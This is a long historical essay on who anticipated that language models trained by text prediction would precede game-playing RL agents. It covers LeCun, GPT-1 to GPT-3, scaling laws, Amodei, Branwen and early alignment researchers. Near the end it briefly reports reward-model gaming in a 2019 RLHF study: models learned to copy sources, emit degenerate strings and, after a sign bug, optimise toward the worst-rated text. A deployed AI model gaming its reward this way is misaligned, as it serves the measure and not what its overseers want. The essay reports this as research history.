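The more information each sample supplies, the fewer samples it takes to train a large network. LeCun quoted a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, that a person would need about 10⁵ pieces of information every second to set all the brain's connections, since the brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. The senses might supply that much information, but rewards come far too rarely.

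The figure for RL is reasonable for an agent that learns only from winning and losing, but less so for AlphaGo Zero, whose search gave it a target probability for every possible move. However, that search needed the exact rules of Go, and LeCun's complaint was about RL without a model of the environment, which he said works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world".

LeCun's argument supports the foundation claim more than it supports the other two. In the abstract of his keynote, *Predictive Learning*, he calls predictive models of the world a necessary component of reinforcement learning that plans ahead. His cake analogy also puts reinforcement learning, the cherry, on top of prediction, and developers did later add a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning after a large amount of prediction.

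The argument gives much weaker support to the order claim, because LeCun did not single out text. He mentioned filling in missing words, but his main example was predicting the next frames of a video. The technique he called "extremely promising" was the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. In slides from October 2019, eight months after GPT-2, LeCun (2019) renamed the cake "self-supervised learning" but still illustrated it with video frames.

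LeCun's arithmetic favours video over text. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a token can carry at most about 16 bits, compared with millions for a video frame. If only the number of bits mattered, video models should have become general first. But LeCun warned beside his figure that "these are unreliable bits", and this turned out to be very important. Most of what changes between video frames is detail that nobody needs to know, whereas people write down what they think is worth telling.

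### Four experiments, 2017 to 2019

Because the loss barely reflects understanding, researchers had to look for it in other ways. They trained a network to predict text, then tested whether it had learned something it was not directly trained to learn.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews (38 billion characters), which took a month on four GPUs. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal values to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The classifier got 91.8% right on a standard set of sentences from film reviews, against 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. It beat every earlier result even when trained on only a few hundred labelled sentences.

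When the team looked for the reason, they found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. On longer film reviews, that unit alone classified 92.3% correctly, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096 together. The team could make the network write positive or negative reviews by fixing the unit's value as it generated text. The network was trained without sentiment labels, and it learned the concept because knowing whether a review is positive or negative helps to predict the next characters.

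This was good evidence that a network can learn an abstract concept by predicting text, but the concept was narrow. The team had chosen the training text to suit the task. On reviews of businesses, where hospitality and atmosphere matter, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Even with the most examples, the network was slightly less accurate than a simple method based on counting phrases. It also did badly at judging whether two image captions meant similar things.

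In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder described a method called ULMFiT. They pretrained a network on general text, using 28,595 Wikipedia articles containing 103 million words. They then continued training it on text from the target task, such as film reviews, and finally trained it to classify. Earlier attempts at this had often failed because the network lost what it had learned. To prevent that, they adjusted only the last layer at first, then included the others one at a time, making smaller changes to the early layers.

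Howard and Ruder tested the method on six datasets, sorting texts by sentiment, topic or type of question, and it beat the best published result on all six. On film reviews its error rate was 4.6%, compared with 7.1% for OpenAI's review network. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it could also read unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained on a hundred times as many. They called language modelling the counterpart of ImageNet for text and expected larger and more varied collections of text to help further. Their forecast about method was clear and correct, but it concerned progress in language processing, not the route to general AI, and they had tested the method only on classifying texts.

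In June 2018, OpenAI tested pretraining on a wider range of tasks with GPT-1. It pretrained the model on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for twelve tests, including exam questions about a passage, choosing the right ending for a story, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model beat the previous best result on nine of the tests, by 8.9 percentage points on the story endings and 5.7 on the exam questions. The same network without pretraining scored 14.8 points lower on average, so most of the benefit plausibly came from pretraining rather than the network's design.

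A smaller experiment in the GPT-1 paper is more relevant to the claim that text prediction would come first. The team tested the model before any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, for example, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability of coming next. Scores on several such tests rose steadily as pretraining went on. The model was learning to do tasks by predicting text, and fine-tuning partly served to bring out what it had already learned.

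In February 2019, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" made testing without fine-tuning the main experiment. Alec Radford, Jeffrey Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a network more than ten times the size of GPT-1, on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for. Without fine-tuning, GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction. It scored 70.7% on 273 puzzles of the trophy-and-suitcase kind, where guessing gets half right. It also answered questions about a passage about as well as some systems trained on the 127,000 examples that came with the test.

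It did poorly on other tasks. Its summaries, which the team obtained by adding "TL;DR:" after an article, were barely better than three sentences picked at random. It answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Its translations from French were far worse than those of specialised systems, though it's surprising that it could translate at all, because the team had tried to remove pages in other languages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

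Over these four experiments, the work needed for each new task fell from assembling a matched collection of text and training a classifier to typing a few words after an article. That trend was a good reason to expect breadth from text models, though performance was a good reason to prefer agents. OpenAI was funding both, and two months after GPT-2, its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions.

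### Alexander's reading of GPT-2

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was one of the first people to argue publicly that the trend mattered for general AI. His essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" appeared in February 2019, within days of the model's release. He was impressed that GPT-2 could translate and summarise a little although nobody had trained it to do either. He answered the objection that it was only matching statistical patterns by saying that human brains may be doing much the same. He already believed that the brain is largely a prediction machine, so he saw a system that picked up new skills from prediction alone as an early, weak version of the right thing.

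He didn't exaggerate what it could do. He compared the best AI of 2019 to "a brain running at 5% capacity", in a passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes in *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence*. GPT-2's writing also contradicted itself. Sarah Constantin pointed out in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* that its unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next.

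Alexander's essay made a public forecast that was specific about the method, fifteen months before GPT-3. Its reasoning has also held up well, because GPT-3's breadth came from skills that nobody had trained it for. But Alexander called GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence without saying that text models would get there before agents trained in games, and a reader who expected the agents to get there first could have agreed with nearly all of the essay. He deserves credit for recognising early the evidence that text models would come first, and somewhat less for the claim itself, which he left readers to infer.

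## Those who bet on scale rather than on one method

Alexander could call GPT-2 a step toward general intelligence without choosing between text and games. Other people thought the choice mattered less than the size of the effort. According to the scaling hypothesis, simple, general networks become more intelligent mainly through more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable weights), and clever design adds little. Its supporters were largely right about where progress would come from. But in 2018 a supporter could have spent money on either Dota 2 or text, and OpenAI spent it on both.

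### Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute"

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding the AI company Anthropic, put the view into an internal memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He described it to Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Clever techniques don't matter very much, he said, and only a few things do. He thought he had listed seven, starting with these:

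1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad
4. the length of training
5. an objective function (the quantity that training tries to improve) that keeps working at any scale

The sixth and seventh had to do with normalisation and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside a network stable while it trains.

The fifth factor is an objective that scales, and Amodei accepted both predicting text and pursuing a goal by RL, as in games. He told Patel that the memo "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular", and that language was then one of several areas, along with robotics, AlphaGo and Dota.

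The third factor does favour text, at least in hindsight. Amodei recalled that models trained on a narrow kind of writing, GPT-1 included, generalised poorly to other kinds, and that this changed when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from all over the web. When he gave GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, doing a crude linear regression that it had never seen in that form. Self-play supplies as many games of Go as anyone wants, but nothing else. But OpenAI had also wanted breadth when it put a thousand environments into Universe, so a colleague who agreed with Amodei about breadth could still have looked for it in games.

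OpenAI never published the memo, but the journalist Kevin Roose quotes two passages from it in *The Essay That Started the AI Race*. In one, Amodei compares training a network to making a snowflake. Nobody can assemble one from bits of ice, so you set the temperature, pressure and humidity, supply enough water, and wait. In the other, he writes that intelligent behaviour comes mostly from a large amount of computing capacity, which developers shape "via interactions with a rich environment" and a suitable training process. That sounds more like Universe than GPT-2. He may have meant "environment" loosely, but the passage isn't evidence that he predicted text would come first.

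The memo's date is slightly uncertain. Roose and Amodei both put it in 2017, but Amodei also said that GPT-1 "had just come out", and OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have meant results he saw inside the company, since he also remembers Alec Radford working on GPT-1 in 2017. If he wrote the memo in 2017, the best evidence for text was the network that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews. By mid-2018, he would also have had GPT-1's results on twelve tests.

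Several early employees told Roose that the memo had changed their thinking, and he credits it with leading OpenAI to scale up its language models. He may well be right, but OpenAI was scaling up its Dota 2 agents in the same years, as one would also expect of people who believed the memo.

Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling trends in 2019, he considered success "a 50/50 thing" and claimed only that it was much more likely than other people thought. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that he and his colleagues measured the trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue for models costing up to $10 billion, at least a million times as much. Even odds seem about right for an extrapolation of that length. But he made both statements from memory, after the bet had succeeded.

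### Hardware forecasts, and what Legg expected

Other people had made forecasts from computing power long before there was a neural network worth scaling. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1998 forecast gave dates but did not specify a method. According to Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Moravec expected affordable computers to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a human in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough much sooner, but thought their owners would reserve them for physics and other prestigious work.

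In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post of December 2009, Shane Legg argued that computing power was unlikely to hold back general AI any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He thought neuroscientists already had a good idea of how the brain does reinforcement learning, but not of how the cortex works. He guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have generative models that could "essentially fill the role of cortex" in a general AI. Generative models learn the structure of their data well enough to produce more of it.

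More than eight years before GPT-1, Legg described a learned model of the world with reinforcement learning attached, which is close to the foundation claim. But he didn't suggest training the model on text, and most of the techniques he listed came from work on perception. He also didn't say which part would become broadly useful first.

Two years later, in "Goodbye 2011, Hello 2012", Legg kept his forecast for human-level AI, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the mean. *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, an essay on a personal website, quotes a nearer forecast he added, "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems it hadn't met before. He didn't say which method would produce it. But when a correspondent asked him what milestone would mean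 human-level AI was within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

Nobody had built the proto-AGI by the end of 2019, when GPT-2 could handle only text. The closest match to Legg's description is probably Gato, a single network that DeepMind announced in 2022, so he was about three years early. Gato could chat, caption pictures, play Atari games and move a robot arm, but it could not process sound. It learned by predicting the next item in recorded sequences, and many of the recordings came from agents that DeepMind had trained by RL.

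### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, published the best-known case for scale, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a month after GPT-2. He drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first and then stopped helping, and a more general method that could use more computing power overtook these programs. Sutton named two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning, and used self-play in Go as an example of learning.

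Sutton doesn't mention language models, and his essay can support either route. Next-token prediction is a general learning method that benefits from enormous computing power, so GPT-3 looks like a very good example of the lesson. But near the end he writes that we want agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model trained on the web contains much of what people have discovered.

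The first reading fits the argument better. Sutton was objecting to researchers who put knowledge into their systems by hand, and he praised modern speech recognition for learning from huge training sets of recorded human speech. Still, the sentence about discovery shows which kind of system he hoped for, and Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as very sceptical of large language models. It would be odd to credit Sutton with forecasting a development he regards as a mistake.

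### How much improvement scale buys

A belief in scale becomes much more useful for planning once someone can say how much improvement a given increase will bring. In "Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically" (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, where Amodei had earlier worked on speech recognition, trained networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech. In all four areas the error fell roughly as a power law,

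error ≈ α · m^(−β)

where m is the amount of training data and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The exponent β ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. At 0.35, doubling the data lowers the error by about 22%. At 0.07, which is about where language modelling came out, doubling lowers it by only about 5%. Anyone choosing a field by its exponent would not have chosen text.

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, Amodei among them, did the more famous study, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", in January 2020. They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured each model's loss. As long as nothing else held the model back, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data, and in the computing power. Details such as whether a network was deep or wide made little difference. For computing power,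 with the constants that Branwen uses in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the law is

L(C) = 2.57 · C^(−0.048)

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI also used for its Dota 2 training, and the loss L is in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Putting in some values gives:

| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 |
| 100 | 2.06 |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 |

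Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 10%, whatever the starting point. A sceptic could object that each further 10% reduction costs ten times as much as everything spent so far, but a supporter could answer that no other part of AI let researchers estimate the result of a multimillion-dollar experiment from a few cheap ones.

Games also have smooth scaling curves. In 2021, Andy Jones, an independent researcher, published one for programs that teach themselves the board game Hex using AlphaZero's approach. But this came a year after GPT-3, and more scale only makes such a program better at Hex.

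### What GPT-3 added

GPT-3 tested the extrapolation. It has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues reported that the power law held, with small deviations, for two orders of magnitude beyond the computing power Kaplan's team had covered.

The gains in ability were less regular. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered 29.9% of the questions on a factual test where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, slightly above a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older model, but far below the best fine-tuned system's 89. The second-largest GPT-3 model, with 13 billion parameters, got about half of two-digit additions right, while the largest got nearly all of them right and about 80% of three-digit additions. No one could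 have predicted from the loss curve that the ability to do arithmetic would appear at that size.

GPT-3 also casts some doubt on the idea that scale alone decided which route came first. As Branwen points out, its training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice OpenAI's estimate of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero. That was a little under five times what OpenAI Five used. Training agents with computing power of the same order had produced superhuman players of single games. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because AlphaGo Zero used much of its computing power to search for moves and generate its own games, and its network was far smaller. But a person who knew only the totals could not have guessed which system would be able to translate French. Amodei's third factor, the breadth of the data, explains much more of the difference.

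### Branwen's strong and weak hypotheses

Branwen asked what the loss curves implied for general intelligence. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the belief in scale. According to the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that works on almost anything, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. According to the weak version, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, and scale then makes each part better.

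He used arithmetic to explain how size could produce a new ability. A network can predict the answers to sums in its training text by memorising them, and it does so at first because tens of thousands of memorised sums take up less room than a general procedure for adding. But a large part of the web contains far more sums than a network can store, so eventually the procedure takes up less room than memorising, and further training favours it. This was a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and he applied it to RL too. Agents trained on hundreds of levels of the video game CoinRun learned to solve those levels individually and did worse on others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

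Branwen attributed the strong hypothesis to OpenAI and the weak one to DeepMind. He thought DeepMind was reconstructing the brain module by module, with secure funding from Google, and would continue for another decade or two. In his view, OpenAI had less money and fewer people and could not have won that way, so it bet that scale would be enough. It would lose little if the bet failed, because it would have ended up behind anyway. He described OpenAI's plan as using simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks and earning enough money from them to build still larger ones. That description fits OpenAI Five as well as it fits anything built on GPT-3.

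Branwen's account of OpenAI agrees with what Amodei has said since. The evidence for his account of DeepMind is thinner. He illustrates its outlook with a phrase about computing power as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms", but the phrase comes from Legg's 2009 post, written before DeepMind existed. AlphaStar and AlphaZero were also large projects, and Branwen grants that DeepMind would spend heavily once it had a method that scaled. He overestimated how long DeepMind would keep to its approach. By 2022, he was listing its own large language models among the successes of scaling.

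He had been highly skeptical of people who believed in scaling since he first took an interest in AI in 2004, but by 2020 he wrote, "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right." The large models of the year or so before GPT-3 had made him think that the curves were starting to bend and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but GPT-3 passed that size with no visible bend.

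One of his calculations seems to mix units. He gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3, which is in bits, and GPT-3's as 1.73, which is in nats, and concludes that the loss had halved. In nats, GPT-2's loss would be about 2.3, so the loss actually fell by about a quarter. That makes the change in abilities more striking, because it came from a smaller improvement in prediction. He also looked ahead to a GPT-4 with a thousand times the computing power, whose loss would be about 28% lower than GPT-3's. He presented this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but by the corrected figure it was probably slightly larger.

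Branwen raised the foundation claim as a question, asking whether people would soon be discussing what then seemed like "ludicrously farfetched schemes". His example was a model a hundred times larger, trained on text, video, images and robotics data, that would serve as the backbone of an RL agent working on thousands of tasks at once, "such as coding". In October 2025 he added "Roughly, yes" in brackets.

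"Roughly" is fair. Developers did train large models on several kinds of data and then apply RL to them across many tasks, with coding among the most important. But Branwen imagined an agent like DeepMind's MuZero, which plans by searching ahead with a learned model of its environment, whereas most of today's agents reason by writing text. He also posed the idea as a question, which is easier to be right about than a prediction. Elsewhere in the essay he writes more directly that large unsupervised models will be "vital components" of future systems, which developers can plug in to supply an understanding of the world, and that the lack of this had been holding back RL and robotics. The 2025 note is clearly dated, but not all of his many other changes to the page are, so the exact wording is worth checking against an archived copy from 2020.

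### An overhang, and the price of the next step

If the curves continued, larger companies could build better models by spending more. In July 2020 Andy Jones asked on LessWrong whether the world was in an "AI overhang", meaning that people could already build a far more powerful system but hadn't because nobody had realised it was possible. He estimated that the computing for GPT-3 cost around $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so they could afford a project a hundred times larger, at perhaps $1 billion. He expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects within months.

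He was right that they could afford it, but too optimistic about how soon they would want to. On 26 October 2020, about five months after the GPT-3 paper, Branwen checked and found that no other organisation had trained a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3. Moravec had expected a similar delay with supercomputers.

Lukas Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, estimated how well larger models might perform and how much they might cost to train. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden grouped the tests into eleven categories and rescaled each so that guessing scored 0 and the best possible performance scored 1. He then plotted the scores against each model's loss, and used Kaplan's laws to estimate how many parameters N and training tokens D a lower loss would require.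 Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, which he converted into dollars.

Most categories had improved steadily and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic and unscrambling words, where the smaller models showed no progress and the larger ones then improved very fast. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and expected the straight lines to be too optimistic near the top and the S-curves to be somewhat too pessimistic. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least 1,000 times more computing power, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times more would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. He lowered his estimate to $10–100 billion after allowing for better algorithms and possible bottlenecks such as data, and cheaper hardware could reduce it to $1–10 billion over the next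 five to ten years.

Text might run short first. The largest public collection of web pages held a little under 10¹² words, and Google's scanned books held perhaps 4 × 10¹². Finnveden thought developers could probably find at least ten times as much text as the web collection held, though some of it would be lower quality.

Finnveden's forecast was much more careful than anything the supporters of scale had produced before GPT-3, and more modest. He expected a model with near-perfect scores to handle customer service, routine assistance and some research support, but probably not most of the economy. The tests gave little evidence of whether a model could form long-term plans or have new scientific ideas.

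Finnveden also gave a reason why skill with text might take less compute to learn. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had used the concept of a horizon in a draft report on AI timelines. A horizon is the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a language model this is one token, which a person reads in about a quarter of a second. For a task whose success becomes clear only much later, the horizon might be 100,000 times as long, and training would take correspondingly more compute. If that is correct, text prediction should reach human level long before agents that learn long tasks directly. However, Finnveden was unsure whether the horizon was a coherent measure.

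### Branwen's predictions in 2022

Two years after GPT-3, Branwen reviewed the record in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Models were still improving along the same scaling curves, and Google, DeepMind and Facebook had all built large ones. Kaplan's team had recommended spending most extra computing power on larger networks, but DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed in 2022 that developers should increase the training text about as fast as the parameters. Branwen expected developers to stop enlarging models that use all their weights on every token, and to train models of the existing size more thoroughly.

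He has since graded several of his 2022 predictions. He says his most important mistake was predicting that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT appeared six months later, and those companies rushed to compete with it.

His prediction about agents is harder to judge. He expected a successor to Gato to write software, control robots, play games and fill in web forms, having learned them all together as sequences to predict. He thought RL agents might go "overnight" from the most troublesome part of the field to a general product that developers could fine-tune for their own tasks. The successor never appeared because, according to Branwen, Google's chief executive ended that line of work after ChatGPT came out, merging the company's two AI laboratories and having them build a rival language model.

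## Alignment researchers who planned for language models before 2022

While Branwen and Finnveden were working out what larger language models might do, a few alignment researchers were asking how people could use such models safely. Some had started before GPT-1 existed. They rarely published forecasts, so most of the evidence is their choice of research topics. Those choices show which kinds of system they took seriously, but not necessarily which they expected, since a careful researcher may also prepare for something they think is unlikely.

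### Christiano's advice and his plans

Paul Christiano's mid-2010s essay *Unsupervised learning and AI control* mostly suggests that he was not an early believer in language models, though he later ran OpenAI's work on aligning them. He recommended that alignment researchers work on reinforcement learning, a term he used very broadly for any training guided by outside feedback, including supervised learning from labels.

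The AI researchers Christiano talked to strongly expected unsupervised learning to remove many of the problems. They thought a system that had formed human concepts by itself could take instructions in ordinary language and understand them correctly. Christiano called this "a very reasonable hypothesis" but wasn't persuaded that it was much more likely than not. He preferred to assume only that developers can train a system to do well at tasks where they can give it feedback.

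Christiano's example was a system that learns from human labels which scenes contain people. As it improves, it gets better at predicting what a labeller would say, including the labeller's mistakes. An unsupervised system might learn which scenes really contain people and be right where the labeller is wrong. Christiano didn't want to count on that, especially for a messier concept like "good".

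He gave several reasons. Researchers could run experiments on existing methods, whereas nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like. Work on existing methods would be especially relevant if powerful AI came surprisingly soon. Feedback would probably stay useful even if unsupervised learning became dominant. He noted that in some approaches a system builds representations without labels, and developers then get useful behaviour from it "by supervised fine-tuning". This describes GPT-1 fairly well, but he mentioned it as one possibility among several and said his advice was "not a strong prediction about the future of machine learning". The essay is better evidence of foresight among the researchers he was arguing with, who expected something close to today's assistants, although he doesn't say they expected it to come from text.

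Christiano's next work points more clearly towards language models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements, as in Leike's reward modelling. His first project at OpenAI, in 2017, used simulated environments. He intended to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, because he thought language was the most important domain for studying alignment. Alec Radford helped him build a prototype with an older type of network in mid-2017, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around then, "had more conviction" about language models and started a larger team in 2018.

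If Christiano remembers correctly, he and Irving were planning to apply RL to language models about a year before GPT-1. Although he wrote this in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he had little reason to exaggerate how early he began, because he was defending himself against the charge that RLHF had sped up dangerous AI. He was more accurate about the method than the timing, and says his schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

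### Services, simulated researchers and oracles

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) in January 2019, a month before GPT-2 was released. It challenged the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing goals. Drexler expected developers to automate more and more of AI research and use that to produce a growing collection of services, each performing tasks for people. Together the services could do anything a general AI could, including develop new services. Agents would be one kind of product, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

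One of his main examples was translation systems, which learn from open-ended collections of text. Knowing more about the world helps them translate, but a system with very broad knowledge can still do nothing except translate. He also expected machine learning to produce models, trained partly on text, that predict what people approve of, and he thought advanced machine learning would come before advanced agents.

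Drexler was right that very useful systems could arrive before capable agents, and people did use the first language models much like a service, sending a request and getting back text. But he thought developers would best build broad abilities by combining narrower ones. GPT-3 showed a year later that a single network could learn dozens of tasks without anyone building a component for each. He gets some credit for doubting that agents would come first, but not for predicting that language models would, since he didn't expect broad abilities to come from text prediction.

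*Implications of GPT-2* (Gurkenglas, 2019), a short post on the forum LessWrong, did name the method. It proposed having a later version of GPT-2 write one side of a Turing test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge couldn't tell the model from a person, people could have it imitate alignment researchers. They could then arrange the imitations in what Christiano calls HCH, a structure where a person answering a question can pass parts of it to copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever had trained one could run many copies.

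Gurkenglas contrasted this with both utility-maximising agents and Drexler's services, which makes the post unusually clear about the alternatives it departed from. The post is vaguer about probability, since Gurkenglas only "wouldn't be surprised" if the plan became possible.

One commenter was pretty sure that GPT-2 couldn't complete a prompt to sort the list [3,1,2,2], and later predicted that it would get the median of five small numbers wrong at least a fifth of the time. Another commenter eventually replied that GPT-3 could do arithmetic. GPT-3's arithmetic is good evidence that predicting text can teach a network to calculate, though the first commenter may well have been right about GPT-2.

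Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned alignment researcher, developed the case at greater length in "Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety" (2019). Borrowing LeCun's cake analogy, he considered a general AI made entirely by self-supervised learning, with no RL. He thought this was a real possibility but far from certain. To explain why prediction needs understanding, he pointed out that an expert at a lecture can often finish the lecturer's sentences, while a lost student can only guess that some piece of jargon is coming.

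Byrnes thought that a self-supervised system might be easier to make safe than an RL agent. An RL agent learns to model the world and to act in it at the same time, and developers have to reward good answers even to questions that nobody can answer yet. A self-supervised system learns to predict, and developers can decide afterwards how to get answers out of it. Byrnes hoped this would allow a safe oracle, a system that only answers questions.

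A critic in the comments asked how such an oracle would cure Alzheimer's disease, since a model trained on medical textbooks would repeat what people have said about a cure. Finding a new one takes a long search through possible solutions, and the search might turn up something dangerous. Byrnes answered that good prediction could require search too. To predict the result of an experiment nobody has run, a model might need to understand biology better than any human does. The critic replied that the model might then find the cure and still not give it, because it would produce what a person would probably have written. This is a strong objection to the sufficiency claim, and it helps explain why developers later trained language models to give useful answers.

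Another commenter believed that self-supervised learning was much more likely than RL to lead to general AI. Few public statements from 2019 compare the two methods so directly. But the commenter gave no reason or date, and the comment is more relevant to whether self-supervised learning would be sufficient for general AI than to whether language models would come before RL agents.

Byrnes was more doubtful about language models than his title suggests. He expected researchers to find more brain-like architectures, and thought it somewhat less likely that enlarging the kind of network behind GPT-2 would be enough. He later added a note that he was no longer excited about the direction. His essay "Reward Is Not Enough" (2021) suggests this was because he had come to think that working out new ideas takes trial and error over one's own thoughts, with rewards for the lines of thought that turn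 out well. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason through RL, which fits his later view fairly well, but it started from a language model.

### Reinforcement learning on GPT-2

Irving's team published its first results seven months after GPT-2 came out. In most earlier work on learning rewards from people, an agent acted in a simulated environment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) started instead from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The team trained it to continue passages from books in a happy or vividly descriptive way, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts.

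For each prompt x, the model wrote four texts and a person picked the best. A reward model r, which also started from GPT-2, learned to give the chosen text y_b a higher score than the others, by maximising the logarithm of

P(b) = e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

If the four scores are 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the reward model gives the first text a 61% chance of being the person's choice. The team then trained the language model with the same RL algorithm that OpenAI Five used, on the reward

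R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here ρ is the original model's probability of writing the text y, π is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the original. With β at 0.1, the value the team used for news articles, a summary that training has made 20 times as likely loses about 0.3 from its reward. The reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's texts, so this reduction is noticeable but not huge. Without the penalty, the model learned to write strings like "easily easily easily!"

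On the two style tasks, people preferred writing from the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's writing 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on two to four times as many comparisons made little difference. The model could already write English, so the feedback only had to teach it which kind of English people wanted. An agent starting from random weights would have had to learn the language as well.

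Summaries were much more of a problem. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mainly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. People preferred its summaries to ones written by humans, by 96% to 4% for Reddit and 84% to 16% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were judging accuracy quickly by checking for copying. Copying was a good sign of accuracy, since 55 of 60 copied summaries the team examined contained only statements supported by the source, compared with 12 of 60 from the original model. But the reward model had learned what the labellers did rather than what the team wanted from them, much as one would expect from Christiano's essay.

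On another occasion, a programming mistake reversed both the reward and the penalty. The model stayed fluent but learned to write text that would get the lowest possible ratings. The team had told labellers to reject sexually explicit text, so while the team slept, the model soon began writing only that.

This was an early working example of the foundation claim, and OpenAI had invested staff and computing power in it, so it does well on the test of acting on a belief. But the fine-tuned model wrote at most a short paragraph, and it didn't use tools or respond to a changing environment. The team's safety argument was that people express complicated values in language, and that several proposals for supervising advanced AI need people and models to talk to each other. The team thought language models were "unlikely to be ready" for the full versions of those proposals.

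Applying RL to text was a fairly obvious idea by 2019. In a reply to comments on his 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He was answering people who held him partly responsible for speeding up AI, and the claim makes him less responsible, but the 2019 paper supports it. The paper lists earlier uses of RL for translation, summaries and dialogue, and a separate group was learning rewards from human ratings of summaries at the same time. It took more judgement to make pretrained language models the main place to study alignment while OpenAI's agents were winning at Dota 2.

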